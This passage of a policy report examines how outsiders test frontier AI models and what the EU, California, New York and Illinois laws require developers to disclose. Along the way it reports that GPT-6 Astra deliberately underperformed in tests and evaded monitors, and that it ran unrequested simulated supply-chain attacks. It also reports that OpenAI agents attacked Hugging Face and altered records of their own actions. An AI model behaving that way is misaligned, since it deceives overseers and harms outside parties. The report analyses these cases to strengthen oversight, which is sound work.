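None of these rules can guarantee enough access. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders often get days to test a model when they need weeks, and they can usually only send it questions and read its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from questions and answers with minimal background information up to full access to the model's internal workings, including the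 ability to train it further. They suggest the highest level for models far more capable than their predecessors, because testers with limited access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

Outsiders may increasingly need deeper access to models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in adversarial tests, undetected even by monitors built to catch this. If so, when an outsider can see only the model's answers, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

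A developer can also decline to invite a critical tester back. SecureBio's funding rules don't remove that pressure, because an evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can no longer do this kind of work. Government institutes depend less on developers for money but may still need their permission to test a model before its release.

AISI's evaluation of Astra shows that a government tester can reach an uncomfortable conclusion. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the report, which AISI published on 28 September. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although nobody had asked for an attack and the simulated targets were outside the task.

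This tested how the model behaves by itself, not how much it helps a criminal, but it shows why a second test is valuable. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Anyone who saw only that simulation would conclude that Astra behaved better. AISI found the opposite in its scenario, and could publish the rates without giving instructions for an attack.

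### Evaluators inside the company

A visiting tester cannot easily tell which results a developer left out. Evaluators from outside organisations who work inside the company might be able to, because they could see failed runs, abandoned tests and internal disagreements. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. ANI reported both pledges in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

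Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord does not fulfil the pledges, because an auditor can review a company's controls without working there or running any tests.

The Hugging Face investigation is the best available guide to how embedded evaluators might work. METR and Redwood needed the agents' recorded reasoning to correct OpenAI's account of the attack, and could not have done it just by sending questions to the finished model. But they investigated a single known incident, whereas permanent evaluators would have to decide for themselves what to investigate while working every day alongside the people they were assessing.

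How much the pledges help the public will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one option in which outsiders would learn nothing about the findings, though the company might still fix the problems the evaluators found. At a minimum, a developer could publish the terms of access and let the evaluators say publicly, without its approval, if it withdraws their access or stops them from reporting a serious concern.

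### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in who controls what the public learns.

| Method | What it verifies | Who sees the details | Who pays | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered sharing | Whatever the trusted readers check | Trusted networks or government agencies | The developer and the readers' employers | The developer |
| Attestation | That a hidden detail fits its description | The party that signs | Whoever the developer and the signatory agree on | The developer, unless the signatory can publish separately |
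| Partial release | The style and difficulty of the published items | The test's makers and approved users | The test's makers and their funders | The test's makers |
| Commitment | That a file has not changed | Nobody, until the developer opens it | The developer, at very little cost | The developer, but everyone can see that it has not opened the file |
| Delayed release | Whatever the file contains, but late | Eventually everyone | The developer | The developer |
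| Tests by SecureBio | What the supplied version can do | SecureBio | The developer in some cases | SecureBio; the developer can have business secrets removed, but not bad results |
| Tests by a government institute | What the supplied version can do | Government testers | Taxpayers | The government, and the developer if their agreement allows it |
| Embedded evaluators | How the developer ran its tests and what it left out | The evaluators | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

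For a biological evaluation, a developer would do best to combine several of these methods. It could commit to its danger thresholds before testing, which would prevent it from moving them later. It could let a government institute read the questions and judge whether they bear on a real threat. It could also have an outside tester measure the model and publish the results, which would provide a second score.

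Fraud tests rarely need these methods, because a developer can safely publish nearly all of a simulated scam. Other researchers can then repeat the test and argue about the result in public. A developer that offers only an attestation for such a test should first explain why it can't publish the details.

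## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to report on the dangers of their most capable models. A large developer that finds its model could help someone make a biological weapon will usually have to report this, at least to a public authority. If it finds that the model is good at swindling people, it can probably withhold the result in the three states, and perhaps in the European Union too.

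### The four laws

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on what the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains in detail how to do this (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order its recall. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

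California passed SB 53 in September 2025. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws follow the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

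| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", normally models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Those with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
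| Duty to run tests | Yes | Only those in the developer's own framework | As in California | As in California |
| What the public gets | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| What only an authority gets | The full model report | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | As in New York |
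| Grounds for redaction | For the authority's copy, only national security law; for the public summary, also security and commercial secrets | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law | As in California | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

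A developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York legislators cut the state's penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million to bring them closer to California's.

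The revenue threshold in the state laws spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model as capable as its rivals' without having to publish any results from risk tests. It would have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. If it failed to do so, the penalties in SB 53 would not apply, because they cover only large developers.

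The states require a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it sets and assesses danger thresholds, and to follow it, but none prescribes a particular test. Previously, developers could break their own frameworks without any specific penalty. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The requirement to follow the framework may encourage developers to promise less, since they can be fined for failing to run a test only if they said they would run it.

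The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it can later refuse an audit it had committed to without breaking the law.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three states share a definition of catastrophic risk, which determines most of what a developer has to report. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

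- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the clause on weapons clearly covers a person who uses a model as an assistant. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts largely by itself. That probably includes a case where a criminal tells a model to break into a network and leaves it to work, but probably not one where he works through the attack with the model and checks each step, even if he could never have done it alone. Developers can include this kind of uplift in their frameworks, and many do, but the definition doesn't require it.

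The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. A developer could rely on this exclusion if its model only repeats a textbook, but it would have a weaker case if the model works out why a novice's cell culture died, since no textbook contains a diagnosis of that culture.

In Europe, developers that sign the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The European definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount, so more harms could qualify, but developers have more room to argue that a particular harm does not.

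### A biological result that crosses a threshold

Suppose a large developer sets a danger threshold of 45% on a private virology test, roughly what human experts score. With safeguards off, its new model scores 52%. The developer adds filters that block dangerous questions and decides to release the model.

In California, a developer must publish a summary of the assessment and the result by the time it releases the model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include this in an ordinary model report. But SB 53 doesn't define a summary, so two sentences might be enough, one saying that the model exceeded the threshold for biological risk and the other that the developer added filters that an outside company tested. Readers might never learn the model's score, the experts' scores or the number of questions.

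The developer would be taking a serious legal risk if it didn't report that the model had crossed the threshold, because it must summarise the results and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That prohibition could also deter selective reporting. But it doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that honestly overestimates a model's safety because of a weak test has a defence.

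California's officials would learn no more than the public about the released model. The Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries, normally every three months, but they cover only the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of these risks public too, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

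SB 53 doesn't clearly oblige a developer to announce a higher score found after release. Suppose the model scores only 30% before release, and three months later a tester finds a better way to prompt it and gets 52%. California requires a new public report only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and the same model with a better prompt is neither. The developer would have to stop repeating its earlier reassurance, because it could no longer do so in good faith. But it wouldn't have to file an incident report, because crossing a threshold isn't a "critical safety incident", which normally requires actual harm.

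The Code of Practice handles this situation much better, because it requires a developer to update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for instance because testing methods have improved. The developer has five business days from confirming the update to send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must usually send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, even without such grounds.

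The AI Office would also learn far more about the original test. The developer has to supply all the relevant results and explain:

- how it ran and scored the test, and what the tasks were
- how it elicited the model's best performance
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these apply
- how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model
- why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would make that conclusion untenable

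STREAM recommends publishing much the same information. A developer that signs the Code must tell the regulator what would have changed its conclusion. No developer in the 2025 audit of model reports had stated this.

It must also hand over at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is a small number. If the model refused to answer one question in ten, the chance that the samples would include a refusal is

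1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 20 samples it would be about 88%. The AI Office can ask for more, and has good reason to when a result is close to a threshold.

The AI Office may not have the test results on release day. If it believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report must justify the release but can omit the detailed results, so officials could be unable to check that justification for the model's first three weeks on the market.

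Europeans outside the AI Office would see much less. The Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive material. For a model that has crossed a biological threshold, the summary should at least describe the result and the safeguards in general terms. A virologist who wanted to check the test would still need the developer's consent.

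New York's requirements for the public report are almost the same as California's. But an office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to require summaries to include the score, the human baseline and whether safeguards were on. California's officials have no comparable general power under SB 53.

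Illinois does the most to verify what developers disclose. It is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and let the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking.

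An auditor in Illinois could therefore read the withheld details of the virology result and determine whether the developer had followed its own framework. But the audit covers compliance with the law, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model.

### A poor result on fraud

Suppose the same developer runs a test of romance scams. Over two weeks of conversation, the model persuades 40% of volunteers to send a small sum to a stranger, while human scammers persuade 15%. The developer has no good way to prevent this, but releases the model without mentioning the test.

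The state laws probably don't cover this. Their definition of catastrophic risk does include "theft by false pretense", a legal name for swindling people out of their property, in its list of crimes. But the result must also meet the other conditions, and it would probably fail two of them.

One requirement of the definition is a lack of human oversight. Scam gangs have managers who choose the targets, watch the conversations and collect the money. As long as these managers meaningfully supervise the model, the fraud falls outside the definition, no matter how many workers the model replaces.

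The other condition is the scale of a single incident. If each victim loses $20,000, it takes 50,000 victims to reach $1 billion. Thousands of romance scams with different victims don't look like one incident, although none of the three laws defines "incident". A prosecutor might argue that a single AI agent running 50,000 scams by itself is one incident. Gangs don't work that way today, but the argument could become serious as agents improve.

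Ordinary fraud therefore almost certainly falls outside the definition. None of the three state laws would require the developer to run the test or, if it did, to publish the result or send it to an official. The ban on misleading statements wouldn't help much either, because it concerns catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its own framework. A false claim that the model is useless to scammers might break consumer-protection law, but a developer that said nothing would be much harder to challenge.

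Even if the developer voluntarily added fraud to its framework, the state laws might not cover fraud. They define a framework in terms of catastrophic risks, so the developer could argue that a promise about smaller crimes isn't part of it.

The rules are less clear in Europe. The Code's category of harmful manipulation covers deception aimed at large populations, and a model that can win strangers' trust over many conversations has much of the ability this requires, so a cautious developer might include the romance result in its model report. Another might argue that the category covers threats to democracy and fundamental rights, not stolen savings. The Commission's examples of systemic risk, quoted by the security association ASIS International, are risks to fundamental rights and safety, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control. Even if the developer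 included the result in its model report, the public might see only a line about manipulation.

This is a poor outcome, because the fraud test is by far the safer one to publish. Like the developers' frameworks, the state laws prioritize single disasters. Legislators had reasons to keep the laws narrow, since covering every harmful use would mean far more paperwork and more disputes. But they could have required developers to publish the results of any fraud tests they run, without requiring them to run any.

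### Are the redaction clauses too wide?

In all three states, a developer can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds are broad enough to cover almost anything a developer might in good faith want to withhold. But the redaction must be necessary, and the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

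The list leaves out some common reasons for secrecy, so a developer can't redact a score because it is embarrassing or might help someone sue. It also can't redact test questions just to keep them out of training data, although it might claim that its private questions are trade secrets.

The word "summaries" probably matters more than the wording about redactions. A developer has to explain why it removed a number from a published document, but not why it wrote a summary that never included the number. In the virology example, it could omit the 52%, the human baseline and the number of questions without using the redaction clause. Narrower grounds for redaction would leave this gap open, so listing the facts that every summary must contain would be more useful.

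Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions. This seems right for redactions, because no Californian official routinely compares the published document with the original. The attorney general can sue, but first needs a reason to suspect something is wrong.

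Whistleblowers are a safeguard because SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. But amendments removed contractors from this protection, according to the analysis for the California Legislature. Developers often hire outside experts for red-teaming, so some of the people who know most about a bad result may lack this protection.

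The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to show state authorities their unredacted safety protocols on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The final law requires developers only to keep the unredacted text. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final version reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry.

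Illinois partly fills the gap with auditors, who can see what the developer removed and who check whether it followed the rules on redaction. An auditor could therefore report that a redaction was unnecessary. However, the developer may also redact the audit report before publishing it. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy, and the Illinois act allows redactions even in the version they can see on request. A developer that hid an auditor's criticism without a valid ground would break the law, but officials might have trouble finding out.

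### Do the filings expose secrets?

Developers worry that what they tell a government will leak. California's legislators partly accepted this concern. They found that reports on incidents and internal use may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed, and they exempted those reports from the state's public records law. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

The public reports that the states require carry little risk of exposing dangerous information or trade secrets. A developer writes the summary itself, so it can leave out anything dangerous, and admitting that its model crossed a threshold reveals no trade secret. Internal-use summaries are more sensitive, because they may reveal that a developer has a powerful model nobody else knows about. But they are also only summaries, and California must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

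By contrast, a European model report under the Code has to describe the training method and, at a high level, the techniques the developer intends to use over the next six months. It may also have to mention a new architecture or a discovery about how to make models more capable. Competitors would value this information much more than a virology score. The samples could also be hazardous, since the model's answers to a biological weapons test with safeguards off may include correct instructions.

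Developers can't redact any of this from the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it, but they can send the copy through a secure channel, and the AI Act requires officials to keep it confidential. These protections reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it. A sensible compromise would be for officials to read the most dangerous samples on the developer's premises, as auditors may have to do in Illinois, so that there is no second copy to steal.

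Confidentiality prevents outsiders from knowing whether developers are obeying the law. SB 53 was already in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so the attack would probably count as a critical safety incident only if a model had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some agents altered the records of their own actions, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough. If OpenAI filed a report with California, journalists could not obtain it through the public records law.

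There is little evidence so far that legal duties make developers more open about misuse. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European Code scored slightly higher in the 2025 transparency index than those that had not. But most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, not risk evaluations. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign, and the index came out before the Commission could enforce the rules.

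Official reports will add only a little evidence. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents. New York's office must do the same from January 2028, and Illinois's agency must publish its first report by January 2029. The information about incidents will be anonymised and aggregated, so a reader may learn, for example, that developers reported three incidents in a year, but not which models were involved or what the developers had predicted from their tests.
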